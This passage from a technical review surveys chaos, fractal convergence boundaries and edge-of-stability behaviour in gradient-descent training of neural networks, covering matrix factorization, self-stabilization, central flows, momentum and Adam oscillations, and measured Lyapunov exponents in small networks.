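General matrix factorization replaces the number y with a matrix Y and fits UᵀV to it. A change of coordinates makes Y diagonal. Suppose the i-th columns of U and V are both orthogonal to the j-th columns of U and V whenever i ≠ j. Gradient descent preserves this property, so the i-th columns of U and V behave exactly like the vectors u and v in the problem above, with the i-th diagonal entry of Y as their target.

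All the results also hold for such starts, which include the multiples of the identity matrix that researchers often use. The column pair with the smallest critical step size sets the limit for the whole problem. For example, if Y has diagonal entries 1 and 3 and both factors start at twice the identity, the critical step size is 2/3 for the first pair and 1/3 for the second, so the limit is 1/3.

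Randomly chosen matrices almost never satisfy the orthogonality condition, and Liang and Montúfar do not prove whether nearby trajectories move toward orthogonality or away from it. In their simulations with general starting points, it was still unpredictable which minimum gradient descent would reach from near the boundary of convergence. The boundary was not smooth even without regularization, so the ellipsoid seems to be specific to orthogonal starting points. With three factors instead of two, the boundary looked fractal even without regularization.

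The final loss can be much easier to predict than which minimum gradient descent reaches. *Global Stability and Loss Convergence in Matrix Factorization* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that the loss converges in general matrix factorization even if gradient descent enters regions where the sharpness of the minima is at or above 2/η. The loss may oscillate or rise at first. If the factors are large enough to represent any target matrix, the loss reaches its global minimum except from a few starting points that lead to saddles. The minimum reached can still depend sensitively on the starting point, because minima with very different norms can have the same loss.

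For neural networks with polynomial activation functions, such as units that square their inputs, Liang and Montúfar prove only part of the folding mechanism. They show that after a set of zero volume is removed, the update is a *covering map* on each remaining piece of parameter space, which means it lays one or more sheets over its image without creases. The result applies to networks of any depth and width, with a polynomial loss and all but finitely many step sizes.

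Chaos also requires some region to be stretched over itself several times and to contain the boundary of a basin of attraction. The theorem establishes neither condition, and a covering map may have only one sheet, in which case it does not fold anything. The theorem also does not apply to ReLU networks, for which Liang and Montúfar have only experiments.

### Fractals in the step size

A fractal in starting points appears when the step size is fixed and the starting point varies. One can also fix the starting point and vary the step size. Julia sets and the Mandelbrot set, which are fractals produced by repeating z → z² + c with complex numbers, differ in the same way. A Julia set comes from varying the starting value of z with c fixed, while the Mandelbrot set comes from varying c with the starting value fixed.

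Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, took the second approach. The network had 16 inputs, 16 hidden tanh units and one output, with one step size for the input weights and another for the output weights. Every run started from the same weights and used the same data. Sohl-Dickstein trained the network for 500 or 1,000 full-batch steps at each point on a grid of step sizes, marked whether training converged or diverged, and repeatedly zoomed in on the boundary between the two outcomes. New structure kept appearing across more than ten orders of magnitude in scale.

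The same thing happened with ReLU units, with a linear network, with a single training example and with random batches. A sixth experiment varied the average initial weight along one axis and a shared step size along the other, so it changed both the starting point and the update rule.

Some parts of such a boundary are not fractal. If the step size for the input weights is almost zero, only the output weights learn. The loss is then quadratic in the trained weights, so training converges when the output step size is below a single threshold and diverges when it is above. Sohl-Dickstein saw fractal structure only at the boundary between success and failure, but noted that the best settings often lie near that boundary.

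In *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, Torkamandi (2025) found similar patterns in a small language model with 95,973 parameters. The model was trained with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step for each parameter, using separate step sizes for the attention layers and the rest of the network. Estimates of the boundary's dimension ranged from about 1.54 to 1.98. A run counted as converged if its loss met several cutoffs near the end of training, so the boundary separates successful runs from unsuccessful ones, some of which may have stayed bounded.

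A fractal in the space of step sizes does not imply a fractal in the space of starting points, or vice versa. In the unregularized factorization problem, almost every starting point has a single critical step size that separates converging step sizes from diverging ones. Yet near that critical step size, the minimum that gradient descent reaches is extremely sensitive to the starting point.

### How little nonconvexity is enough?

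The boundary in step sizes can be fractal even with one parameter. Liu (2024), in *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, added a cosine ripple to a parabola:

L(x) = x² + a cos(2πx/ℓ)

where a is the height of the ripple and ℓ its wavelength. Starting from x = 1, Liu ran 1,000 updates at each of a large number of step sizes between 0 and 1.5, and counted how many neighboring pairs had different outcomes, one bounded and the other divergent. On a smooth problem, this count stops growing as the grid becomes finer. For a = 0.2 and ℓ = 0.1, it kept growing almost in proportion to the number of grid points, which gives a fractal dimension of about 0.996. The maximum on a line is 1.

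The curvature of this loss is 2 − a(2π/ℓ)² cos(2πx/ℓ), which becomes negative somewhere once a/ℓ² exceeds 1/(2π²), or about 0.05. In the simulations, the boundary became fractal close to this value. With ℓ = 0.1, a ripple only about 0.0005 high is enough to make the loss nonconvex. The ripple can also multiply the parabola, as in x²(1 + a cos(2πx/ℓ)). This loss is always nonconvex somewhere, and for the same values of a and ℓ the dimension was about 0.837.

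Liu found this transition numerically and does not explain why it coincides with the loss function becoming nonconvex. The transition concerns the boundary of divergence and does not mean that chaos requires nonconvexity, since gradient descent can be chaotic on logistic regression, whose loss is convex.

A fractal with a high dimension can still occupy a narrow range of step sizes. The added ripple changes the slope by at most 2πa/ℓ, so far from zero the parabola's slope is much larger than the ripple's, and the iterates cannot diverge for any η below 1. The whole fractal therefore lies at or above η = 1, the stability threshold of the parabola alone. Liu remarks that anyone choosing a step size is unlikely to hit a very narrow fractal boundary by accident.

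### When more precision hardly helps

The boundaries described so far are thin, so most starting points have a neighborhood in which every run has the same outcome. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, describe a more extreme possibility, a *riddled* basin. In any neighborhood of a starting point in such a basin, however small, a positive fraction of points lead to a different outcome.

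The main example is a network with two hidden tanh units and four weights, trained by full-batch gradient descent on eight data points. If the two units have identical weights, they receive identical updates and remain identical. At step size η = 2.7, the set of these symmetric states contains a chaotic attractor. Its Lyapunov exponent is about 0.119 along the set and −0.019 in the least stable direction away from it. Because the second value is negative, many nonsymmetric starts are drawn to the attractor. But the attraction is weak, and in some places on the attractor small deviations from symmetry grow. Runs that escape there can diverge or end up with hidden units that have opposite weights.

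Ly and Gong measured an uncertainty exponent of about 0.08. Halving the chance of a wrong prediction would therefore require knowing the starting point with nearly 6,000 times the precision, compared with about 2.5 times for the regularized factorization problem. They also report exponents close to zero in much larger networks, but treat these as a sign of riddling, not proof.

The outcomes in the small network differ from those in factorization because a run that reaches the chaotic attractor never settles at a minimum. This riddling also depends on a large step size. As Ly and Gong increased η from small values, the network first had no riddled basins, then a mixture of riddled and ordinary regions, and finally fully riddled basins.

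## Why do networks trained with large steps often oscillate in an orderly way?

Neural networks cross the stability threshold in ordinary training, yet they usually neither diverge nor go through the period-doubling cascade seen on the double well. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness of networks as they trained them with full-batch gradient descent. One network had two hidden layers of 200 tanh units and learned to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With η = 0.01, the threshold 2/η is 200.

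The sharpness started below 200 and rose as the loss fell. Once it passed 200, which is 2/η here, the parameters began to swing back and forth along the direction of greatest curvature, slightly farther each time. After about 215 steps, the swings were large enough to make the loss jump. On a quadratic they would have kept growing, but here the loss began to fall again, unevenly, and the sharpness stayed at or just above 2/η for the rest of training, a regime called the edge of stability.

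The rise in sharpness that leads to the edge is called *progressive sharpening*, and it can be very large. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG image classifier with steps small enough to follow the gradient flow, its sharpness climbed from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay below the threshold throughout, gradient descent would need a step size under 0.0009. Keeping the step size small enough for stability slows training. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the tanh network took 3,700 steps at a stable step size and 1,000 at a larger one.

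Sharpening is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained a small network from one starting point with ten optimizers and a wide range of step sizes, using large batches of 4,096 images. After they rescaled the step sizes to account for momentum, the sharpness followed almost the same curve for every optimizer until it neared the edge of stability. The network and the data seem to determine how the sharpness rises, while the optimizer determines where the rise stops. At the smallest step sizes, the sharpness ended below its initial value. Why networks sharpen at all remains largely unexplained.

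### Self-stabilization

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why the swings stop growing. Take a point where the sharpness S equals 2/η, and let u be the unit vector in the sharpest direction. Let x be the displacement of the parameters along u, and y the difference between the current sharpness and 2/η. The slope of the loss along u is about Sx, so one update gives

xₜ₊₁ ≈ xₜ − η(2/η + yₜ)xₜ = −(1 + ηyₜ)xₜ

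The parameters land on the opposite side of the minimum at every step. If the sharpness is 1 percent above the threshold, each step multiplies the displacement x from the minimum by −1.02, so the swings grow a thousandfold in about 350 steps.

A quadratic approximation ends there. The next term in the expansion of the gradient is what contains the swings:

∇L(θ + xu) ≈ ∇L(θ) + xSu + ½x²∇S(θ)

The last term comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which measure how the curvature along u changes as the parameters move, so it contains the gradient of the sharpness. Gradient descent subtracts this term, which moves the parameters toward lower sharpness. The middle term changes sign with x and nearly cancels over two steps, but the last term depends on x², so its effect accumulates.

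Meanwhile, ordinary descent raises the sharpness by ηα per step, where α = −∇L·∇S measures the strength of progressive sharpening. Together, the two effects give

yₜ₊₁ ≈ yₜ + η(α − ½‖∇S‖²xₜ²)

While x is small, the sharpness rises steadily. Once it exceeds 2/η, the swings in x grow, and when x² exceeds 2α/‖∇S‖², the sharpness starts to fall. The swings are still large when the sharpness reaches 2/η, so it keeps falling. Below 2/η the swings shrink, which lets the sharpness rise again. A smooth approximation of these equations has the form of a predator–prey model, in which high sharpness makes the swings grow and large swings reduce the sharpness.

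In that approximation, the cycle repeats at the same size forever. In Damian and colleagues' experiments, however, which included small fully connected and convolutional networks and a two-layer transformer, the cycles died down. The parameters then alternated between the two sides of a slowly moving center, about √(2α)/‖∇S‖ away from it, while the sharpness stayed near 2/η. The paper describes this motion as "far from being chaotic".

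Their theorem covers the case of one unstable direction. It assumes that sharpening continues and that the loss's higher derivatives meet several conditions, and it describes gradient descent for on the order of 1/(η√α) steps. A small cycle in the two equations takes about 4.4/(η√α) steps, so the guarantee covers a time comparable to one cycle and does not establish convergence.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening*, prove more about a much smaller network. It has two inputs, one large but irrelevant and one small that determines the answer. Its loss is

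L = ½λ₁(ab₁)² + ½λ₂(ab₂ − 1)²

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the variances of the inputs, a is the output weight, and b₁ and b₂ are the input weights. The sharpness is close to λ₁a². Learning the useful input raises a, and with it the sharpness. Each update multiplies b₁ by 1 − ηλ₁a², so b₁ starts to swing with growing amplitude once λ₁a² exceeds 2/η. But the gradient for a contains the term λ₁ab₁², so large swings in b₁ shrink a and bring the sharpness back down.

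Liu and colleagues prove that when clipping limits b₁, the loss converges to zero and the final sharpness is at most 2/η for a range of starting points and large step sizes. Self-stabilization still allows considerable overshoot during training, when the sharpness can exceed 2.37/η but never exceeds 4.71/η.

### Why the cascade need not continue

On the double well, both minima have the same fixed curvature, so once they lose stability, gradient descent has no flatter minimum to move to. A network's minima usually form connected sets along which the sharpness varies, so gradient descent can move to a flatter minimum.

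In the factorization problem with target 1, the sharpness threshold at η = 0.9 is about 2.22, so minima with sharpness between 2 and 2.22 are stable. Gradient descent can leave a sharper region and settle at one of these minima. At η = 1, even the flattest minimum loses stability, so gradient descent can no longer settle this way.

On the double well, the period-four orbit appears when the curvature at the minimum reaches about 2.47/η. A network whose sharpness hovers near 2/η stays well below that level. The comparison is only a rough guide, because a network's sharpness changes during the oscillation.

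Flatter places also explain why some runs end just below the threshold. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function with this behavior and proved that the final sharpness is close to 2/η for a large region of starting points. They observed bifurcations outside that region, so the same function can produce both kinds of motion.

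### Where the number 2/η comes from

The self-stabilization argument begins once the sharpness has reached 2/η. Litman derives the number from an exact identity that holds from the first step. Let dₖ be the k-th step and rₖ the curvature of the loss along it, averaged with more weight near the start of the step. The loss then changes by −½‖dₖ‖²(2/η − rₖ). Adding up K steps gives

Σ‖dₖ‖²(2/η − rₖ) = 2(L(θ₀) − L(θ_K))

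If the loss cannot fall below zero, the right side is at most twice the initial loss. If gradient descent keeps taking sizable steps and the loss stays bounded, the sum of the squared step lengths grows without limit while the right side remains bounded. The average of rₖ, weighted by squared step length, must therefore approach 2/η. Litman found that it did in runs at four step sizes.

Litman presents this result as the reason trajectories reach the threshold from any starting point, but that holds only if the steps do not shrink to zero. On a quadratic whose curvature is below the threshold, the steps shrink so fast that their squares have a finite sum, and the curvature does not change. The identity also applies to chaotic motion, such as that on the double well at η = 2, where the same weighted average is exactly 2/η. The result therefore explains why any persistent oscillation has an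 average curvature of 2/η, but not why networks oscillate in an orderly way.

### Central flows

Even when the individual swings are hard to predict, their average effect may be simple. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, split the trajectory into a slowly moving center and a fast oscillation around it. Averaging the expanded gradient over the oscillation removes the xSu term and leaves an equation for the center w:

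dw/dt = −η(∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w))

Here σ² is the average of x², and one unit of time is one update. At the edge of stability, Cohen and colleagues choose σ² so that the sharpness stays at 2/η. This gives σ² = 2α/‖∇S‖², the square of the amplitude at which the self-stabilization cycle settles. The resulting curve, called the *central flow*, follows the downhill direction after removing the part that would raise the sharpness above 2/η.

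The loss along the central flow never rises. The average loss along the actual trajectory is higher by about σ²/η, because the iterates lie on the sides of a valley while the central flow lies near its floor. A training curve can therefore jump up and down while the central flow makes steady progress.

When several directions reach the threshold, a matrix of variances and covariances replaces σ². Cohen and colleagues tested the method on six architectures with small image and sorting tasks. In a vision transformer, the swings in three unstable directions looked erratic, but the central flow accurately predicted their variances. This doesn't make the swings themselves regular, because chaotic motion can also have predictable statistics, as the Gibbs distributions of Kong and Tao's rippled losses show.

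The central flow becomes a less accurate approximation as the step size grows. At very large step sizes, gradient descent sometimes diverged in the middle of training, which the central flow never does. ReLU units also reduce its accuracy, as do large spikes and strong higher-order terms, which were both more common with cross-entropy than with squared error. The derivation is heuristic, so the evidence for the approximation comes from these experiments.

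### Edge Flow

Because the central flow holds the sharpness at 2/η from the moment it arrives, it misses the overshoot that follows. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, restores it by giving the oscillation its own equation of motion:

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

In Edge Flow, the center follows the average of the gradients at the two ends of the swing, and a third equation keeps the swing turned toward the sharpest direction. One update corresponds to a time of η. The swings take time to grow after the sharpness passes 2/η, so the sharpness overshoots this threshold, falls back and then oscillates around it with decreasing amplitude. In image classifiers trained with η = 0.02, Edge Flow reproduced this damped oscillation and the loss spikes at its onset.

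In the model, the center has to turn sharply toward flatter regions when x becomes large, which may explain the spikes. When Marion simulated this in a small network, dividing each step into eight smaller ones suppressed the spike but left the self-stabilization intact. Starting with larger swings reduced both the spike and the overshoot because the correction began sooner.

However, the simulation with undivided steps best matched the frequency of the real oscillation, so part of the agreement with gradient descent depends on the coarse steps, not the continuous equations. Edge Flow also represents the oscillation by a single direction, and once several directions were unstable, the sharpness under gradient descent settled farther above 2/η than the model predicted. Marion leaves a proof of the feedback loop, and extensions to random batches and adaptive optimizers, to future work.

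### Period-two orbits under momentum

Momentum changes the limit on sharpness, but Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness still rises to the limit and stays there. If β is the fraction of each step carried into the next, the limit for standard momentum is (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η at β = 0.9. For Nesterov momentum, a variant that responds earlier to changes in the gradient, the limit is (2 + 2β)/(η(1 + 2β)), or about 1.36/η at the same β. Some optimizers use a weighted average of past gradients instead of a sum. At β = 0.9, this makes the steps a tenth as long and raises the limit for standard momentum to 38/η.

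On a quadratic, plain momentum diverges when the step size exceeds the stability limit. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (Itin, 2026) studies optimizers that prevent this by shortening steps when the momentum is large. In a model with one direction of curvature, such an optimizer has a symmetric period-two orbit above the limit, alternating between two points equally far from the minimum on opposite sides. The amplitude of this oscillation adjusts until the shortened step is exactly at the stability limit.

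Itin proves that this orbit is stable if a 1 percent increase in momentum near it lengthens the step by more than 0 but less than 1 percent, and unstable if the increase shortens the step. VRAdam, a variant of the Adam optimizer, does not meet this condition for stability at large step sizes because its damping shortens the step as the momentum grows. Under its damping rule, the symmetric orbit loses stability at twice the threshold step size. Without momentum, the model then goes through period doubling, and its Lyapunov exponent becomes positive at about 2.66 times the threshold.

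With momentum, some trajectories in the model ended in period-four cycles or chaos even though the period-two orbit was stable. Rules with a fixed cap on step length already failed in this way at β = 0.9. A rule whose step eventually grows like the square root of the momentum reached the period-two orbit from every sampled start up to β = 0.99.

In this model, the optimizer keeps the motion bounded. Under ordinary momentum, the shape of the loss has to keep it bounded, and the theorem does not cover that case. The evidence from networks is mixed. In a fully connected network trained on full batches, optimizers that met the stability condition stayed near the predicted edge. On ResNet-18, a larger image classifier, just matching the effective step size reproduced much of these optimizers' apparent benefit.

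Itin also shows why the oscillation can start late. While the sharpness is below the threshold, every step shrinks the swings, and they must regrow after the sharpness crosses it. With averaged momentum at β = 0.9, a run whose sharpness starts at half the threshold doesn't leave the unstable minimum until the sharpness reaches about 1.08 times the threshold, however slowly it rises. Noise shortens the delay by keeping the swings from becoming too small. This agrees with the Edge Flow simulations, where larger initial swings reduced the overshoot.

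### Adam's own feedback

Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. According to *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (Fong and Yang, 2026), this creates a feedback loop that works even on a quadratic, where gradient descent cannot lower the curvature. If the motion is unstable, the gradients grow, which increases the divisor and shortens the steps. If it is stable, the gradients shrink and the steps lengthen.

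Fong and Yang track the *active curvature*, the curvature along the gradient after Adam's rescaling, measured in units where the threshold is 2. In their experiments, it stayed near 2 even when the largest rescaled curvature was well above 2. Directions with large curvature but almost no gradient have little effect on the motion.

On a quadratic that curves in only one direction, Adam has an exact period-two orbit on which the active curvature is 2 and the gradient reverses at every step. Fong and Yang prove that, at Adam's standard settings, the active curvature on such a quadratic cannot stay below about 1.99 forever. It is harder to guarantee that the curvature falls back after rising above the threshold, because with momentum some trajectories shrink while the curvature stays above it. Their results for general losses cover only Adam without momentum.

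They also observed repeated gradient reversals in networks ranging from small fully connected ones to the language model GPT-2 medium. These reversals are consistent with a two-step oscillation, but they do not rule out chaos, because the size of the swings can vary irregularly while their direction keeps alternating.

### The threshold with random batches

When each step uses a random batch, the full-batch sharpness usually levels off below 2/η, and smaller batches lead to a lower level. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that a different quantity, *batch sharpness*, settles at 2/η. It is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, averaged over batches with more weight given to larger gradients.

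Random batches make the parameters jitter even in flat regions, so oscillation alone does not show that training has reached an edge. Andreyev and Beneventano distinguish oscillation caused by noise from oscillation caused by curvature by raising the step size or reducing the batch size during training. Oscillation caused by noise grows and quickly settles at a new size, whereas if curvature is the cause, the loss shoots up in a catapult. In their experiments, catapults followed such a change only after batch sharpness had reached 2/η. Occasionally, several unusually sharp batches in a row could also trigger a catapult without a change in settings.

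### What could push a network past orderly oscillation?

Self-stabilization fails if there is no flatter region to move to. *On the Unstable Convergence Regime of Gradient Descent*, by Chen, Peng and colleagues, restates a general theorem about this case that Ahn, Zhang and Sra proved. Suppose that at every point with zero gradient, either the sharpness is above 2/η or the loss curves downward in some direction. Then, under mild technical conditions, for almost every starting point, gradient descent does not converge to any of these points. The theorem does not determine whether the iterates cycle, become chaotic or diverge. Proofs of chaos exist for problems that reduce to the double well, such as the balanced two-layer chain, but not for ordinary deep networks.

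Very rapid sharpening could also disrupt the balance. In the two equations for x and y, finite steps make a small cycle grow by about 4.5 percent per turn when η√α is 0.01, and by about 56 percent when it is 0.1. Curvature in other directions can damp the cycles, which probably explains why the measured ones shrank. If the damping is too weak, the swings may grow beyond the region where the third-order approximation holds. No theorem shows that this leads to chaos in a network.

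The most common complication is that several directions become unstable. In the vision transformer that Cohen and colleagues trained with η = 0.01, the largest eigenvalue reached the threshold at about step 2,900 and the next one at about step 3,600. With k unstable directions, the swings in each direction affect the curvature in the others, and the motion involves on the order of k² interacting quantities. Cohen and colleagues describe this motion as often chaotic. Damian and colleagues saw fairly regular motion with one unstable direction and much more irregular motion with several, but left the analysis of multiple unstable directions open.

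These experiments typically have several unstable directions, so the oscillations at the edge of stability are often only partly orderly. The sharpness stays near 2/η and the averages remain predictable, but the individual swings may be unpredictable. Determining whether those swings are chaotic or just complicated requires measuring their Lyapunov exponents.

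## What has been measured in neural networks?

To test whether training is chaotic, researchers start two copies of a network from almost identical parameters, train both in exactly the same way, and track how fast they separate. This is stronger evidence than an irregular loss curve, which does not show that training is chaotic. In these tests, copies of a digit classifier separated rapidly in the first steps of training, while copies of a small transformer hardly separated late in training.

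### Early experiments

In 2020, Kong and Tao trained a small network to predict airfoil noise from a public dataset, using full-batch gradient descent. The network had five inputs, 16 hidden units and one output, for a total of 113 weights and biases. The parameters settled at a local minimum with η = 0.0005, but did not settle with η = 0.02 from the same starting point. The loss kept fluctuating, as did the weight and the bias that Kong and Tao plotted, and the histograms showed each of them spread over a range of values.

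This fits their theory that large steps can make gradient descent converge to a distribution instead of a point. The experiment shows that training did not settle, but it does not establish chaos. A long cycle also produces a spread-out histogram, and the experiment compared two step sizes, not two nearby starting points.

Two 2022 papers brought the word "chaotic" into wider use for network training. Liang and Montúfar cite one, *Chaotic Dynamics Are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD* by Herrmann and colleagues, for the finding that trajectories from nearby starting points can separate exponentially. In the other, Kodryan and colleagues studied networks whose output stays the same when the weights are rescaled, and called a regime between convergence and divergence *chaotic equilibrium*. Training in this regime need not have a positive Lyapunov exponent, since random batches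 can also keep the loss hovering at one level.

### Rapid separation in a digit classifier

Jiménez-González and colleagues measured separation directly in 2025. Their main network had one hidden layer of 64 tanh units and 50,890 weights and biases. They trained it to classify images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using the full batch of 60,000 training images at each step and a constant step size.

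At each step size, they chose 50 random starting points and made five copies of each, shifting every parameter by a random amount between −10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁸. They then trained the original and the copies, and at each step t measured the distance d(t) between them, the sum of the absolute differences over all parameters. The exponent for one starting point is

Λ = (1/τ) · ln(mean d(τ) / mean d(0)),

where the means run over the five copies and τ is the number of steps until the distance stops growing. Averaging Λ over the 50 starting points gives an estimate of the network's largest Lyapunov exponent.

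At η = 10, the distance grew exponentially for about 30 steps and then leveled off. The average exponent was about 0.68, so the distance roughly doubled each step. Thirty doublings turn a shift of 10⁻⁸ into a difference larger than a typical initial weight.

Positive exponents appeared as the step size η rose from 1 to 10. No starting point led to exponential separation below this range, but almost all did above it. At η = 0.01 the loss fell steadily, while at η = 7.5 it moved irregularly for a while before converging. At η = 20 the network learned nothing useful.

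On average, the network reached 90 percent accuracy on test images in the fewest steps when η was near 7.5. At about the same step size, the share of starting points with positive exponents reached 100 percent. Jiménez-González and colleagues conclude that a short period of chaos helps gradient descent search for a solution. They suggest finding this step size before the real training run by narrowing the interval between a value at which almost no copies separate and one at which nearly all do.

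A simpler explanation for the coincidence is that a larger step covers more ground per update, so training should speed up with η until instability interferes. The fastest step size would then lie close to the onset of instability even if chaos contributed nothing. An experiment would have to change the amount of chaos while keeping the step size fixed to separate the two explanations. Reaching 90 percent sooner also does not mean that the final model is better.

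After the irregular start, the sharpness settled close to 2/η, the edge of stability, at both η = 7.5 and η = 10. Jiménez-González and colleagues suggest that the chaotic transient helps the network reach this edge. But such a transient can't be necessary, because the tanh network that Cohen and colleagues trained reached the edge before its loss became irregular.

The range from 1 to 10 probably depends on the unusual starting weights, which came from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. For a layer with 784 inputs, a common standard deviation is about 1/√784, or 0.036. At the start, such large weights push many tanh units into their flat regions, where gradients are small, so the network may tolerate larger steps than usual.

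### Other tasks and a one-dimensional view

Jiménez-González and colleagues repeated the experiment with several other networks:

| Task and network | Parameters | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, 10 hidden units | 83 | 120 training examples |
| MNIST, sigmoid units | 50,890 | training stayed fast over a broad range and slowed only above η ≈ 30 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 32 tanh units | 26,506 | the shortest training time was about 20 times longer |
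| MNIST, two convolutional layers | 9,098 | 40 starting points, target accuracy 80 percent |
| CIFAR-10, 256 hidden units | 789,258 | target accuracy 30 percent |

They also tested ReLU units and two strengths of L2 regularization on MNIST. In every case they found the same general pattern of fast training near the onset of positive exponents, so it doesn't depend on one dataset or one type of unit. But the targets were low, especially on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10 percent, and the largest network was tiny by current standards.

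In a follow-up, *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026) examined how much of this behavior remains when a trajectory is reduced to a single number per step. They took the same MNIST network and computed the distance between every pair of moments in a training run. They then used multidimensional scaling, a standard method, to place the moments on a line while preserving these distances as well as possible.

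The compressed trajectories separated exponentially in the same range of step sizes and gave an accurate estimate of the original exponent. Their separation also leveled off when the full networks stopped resembling each other. The rescaled spacings of the final states along the line followed a similar distribution for different starting points, so the outcome of a single run may be unpredictable while the statistics of many runs are regular. The follow-up used the same network and task as before, so it supports the method of measurement more than the claim that chaos is common.

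### What a finite-time exponent can show

The value of 0.68 for MNIST is a finite-time exponent, measured over about 30 steps. It shows that predicting the parameters much further ahead would require knowing the starting point extremely precisely, but a positive exponent over a limited time does not prove chaos.

The double well is a counterexample. Suppose η = 0.1 and two trajectories start at 10⁻⁸ and −10⁻⁸, on either side of the hilltop. Each step multiplies their distance from the top by about 1.1, so the gap between them grows exponentially for roughly 190 steps, with an exponent of log 1.1 ≈ 0.095. They then converge smoothly to the minima of different wells. The tiny difference in starting point changes the outcome, even though neither trajectory ever overshoots a minimum or wanders.

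Exponents per step are hard to compare across step sizes. Near the hilltop in the same example, the exponent is log(1 + η), which shrinks with the step size even though the final outcome remains just as sensitive to the starting point. Jiménez-González and colleagues counted a starting point as positive only if its exponent exceeded 0.05 and an exponential curve fitted the separation well. On the hilltop, the exponent is below that threshold for every step size under about 0.051. The absence of positive exponents at small steps on MNIST therefore doesn't rule out slow separation. Dividing the exponent by η, which gives a rate per unit of gradient-flow time, would make the comparison fairer.

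On MNIST, the loss rose and fell irregularly at η = 7.5. Small steps never raise the loss, so overshooting must have played a part, and slow separation on hills cannot explain everything that happened.

An early positive exponent also doesn't show whether the chaos lasts. At η = 7.5 the loss later converged, which suggests a chaotic transient rather than a chaotic attractor. To test for lasting chaos, researchers have to follow a trajectory for a long time and repeatedly shrink the gap between it and a nearby trajectory before the gap levels off. The chaos lasts in Ly and Gong's four-weight network.

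#### Rounding error

Computers store weights with limited precision. In single precision, neighboring numbers just above 1 are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so adding 10⁻⁸ to a weight of 1 has no effect. Double precision keeps about 16 digits, enough to record the shift. Jiménez-González and colleagues do not state which precision they used. If they used single precision, their shifts would still have changed the biases, which started at zero, but the initial gap would have been smaller than intended.

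Rounding errors also disturb the trajectory. At an exponent of 0.68, an error of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to order 1 in about 54 steps, so the computed trajectory soon stops following the exact one. Graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time, which can make two otherwise identical runs separate. Training an unshifted copy twice shows whether this happens.

#### Symmetry between units

Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the network's parameters but not its output. A layer of 64 units can be ordered in about 10⁸⁹ ways. Two copies of a network could therefore end up far apart in parameter space and still compute the same function.

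This symmetry can't explain the initial exponential growth, since a gap of 10⁻⁸ is too small for two different units to have traded places. It matters once the gap is large, so researchers have to align the networks' units or compare their predictions to find out whether two trained networks really differ.

### A small transformer late in training

Measuring late in training and following the separation along the trajectory avoids some of these problems. Farid (2026) did this in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* with a very small *transformer*, the type of network used in language models. It had a single block of width 32 and learned to predict the next symbol in 64 short sequences from a random process with 12 symbols. Farid trained it in double precision with full-batch gradient descent at 56 step sizes from 0.02 to 4, and repeated the sweep with three random seeds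 that changed both the data and the initial weights.

In each seed, 48 of the 56 step sizes led to successful training. None of these runs came to rest. To study the oscillation, Farid took the last 400 losses of each run, removed the slow downward trend and calculated how strongly each value correlated with the next. A correlation of −1 means that the loss alternates perfectly between above and below the trend, as it does on a period-two orbit with two different losses. The medians for the three seeds were:

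| Step size η | Correlation between successive losses |
|---|---|
| below 0.05 | −0.99 to −0.97 |
| 0.05 to 0.3 | −0.95 to −0.92 |
| 0.3 to 1 | −0.74 to −0.68 |
| 1 and above | −0.66 to −0.32 |

At small step sizes, the transformer was almost exactly on a period-two orbit that drifted slowly toward lower loss. As the step size grew, the oscillation became larger and less regular, until training diverged. This resembles the sequence on the double well, but Farid does not claim to have found a period-doubling cascade. The 400 loss values, which follow a drifting trend, are too few to reveal cycles longer than two.

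The boundary of divergence was also irregular. With one seed, every step size of 2.04 or more diverged. With another, training failed at a step size of 1.68 but succeeded at 2.47. This would fit the fractal boundaries that Sohl-Dickstein found, but 56 step sizes are too few to measure a fractal dimension.

#### Weak separation despite high curvature

Farid continued 26 of the successful runs and examined the Hessian at successive steps. At every point measured, two to six of its eigenvalues were above 2/η, and the largest was 5 to 14 percent above. But the average curvature along the step equaled 2/η to within 0.2 percent in every run, which agrees with Litman's identity.

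Over 400 steps, the largest Lyapunov multiplier, the average factor by which a small gap grows every two steps, was between 0.9998 and 1.019. This growth was far smaller than the 28 percent per step that a sharpness 14 percent above the threshold would cause in the direction of greatest curvature if that direction stayed fixed. Even the highest multiplier corresponds to an exponent of only about 0.009 per step, at which a gap takes about 74 steps to double. On MNIST, the gap doubled at almost every step.

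Farid describes this motion as "neutral or weakly chaotic". The data can't separate these possibilities well, because a flat direction in the loss gives a multiplier of exactly 1 without any chaos. Even at the highest measured rate, the gap between two nearby runs would grow only about fortyfold in 400 steps, so longer runs are needed to tell slow exponential growth from drift.

The growth may have been weak partly because the direction of greatest curvature kept changing. It turned by a median of 86 degrees per step, almost a right angle. Several directions had similar curvatures and repeatedly replaced one another as the most curved. Farid leaves open why the oscillation stays bounded when several curvatures are above the threshold.

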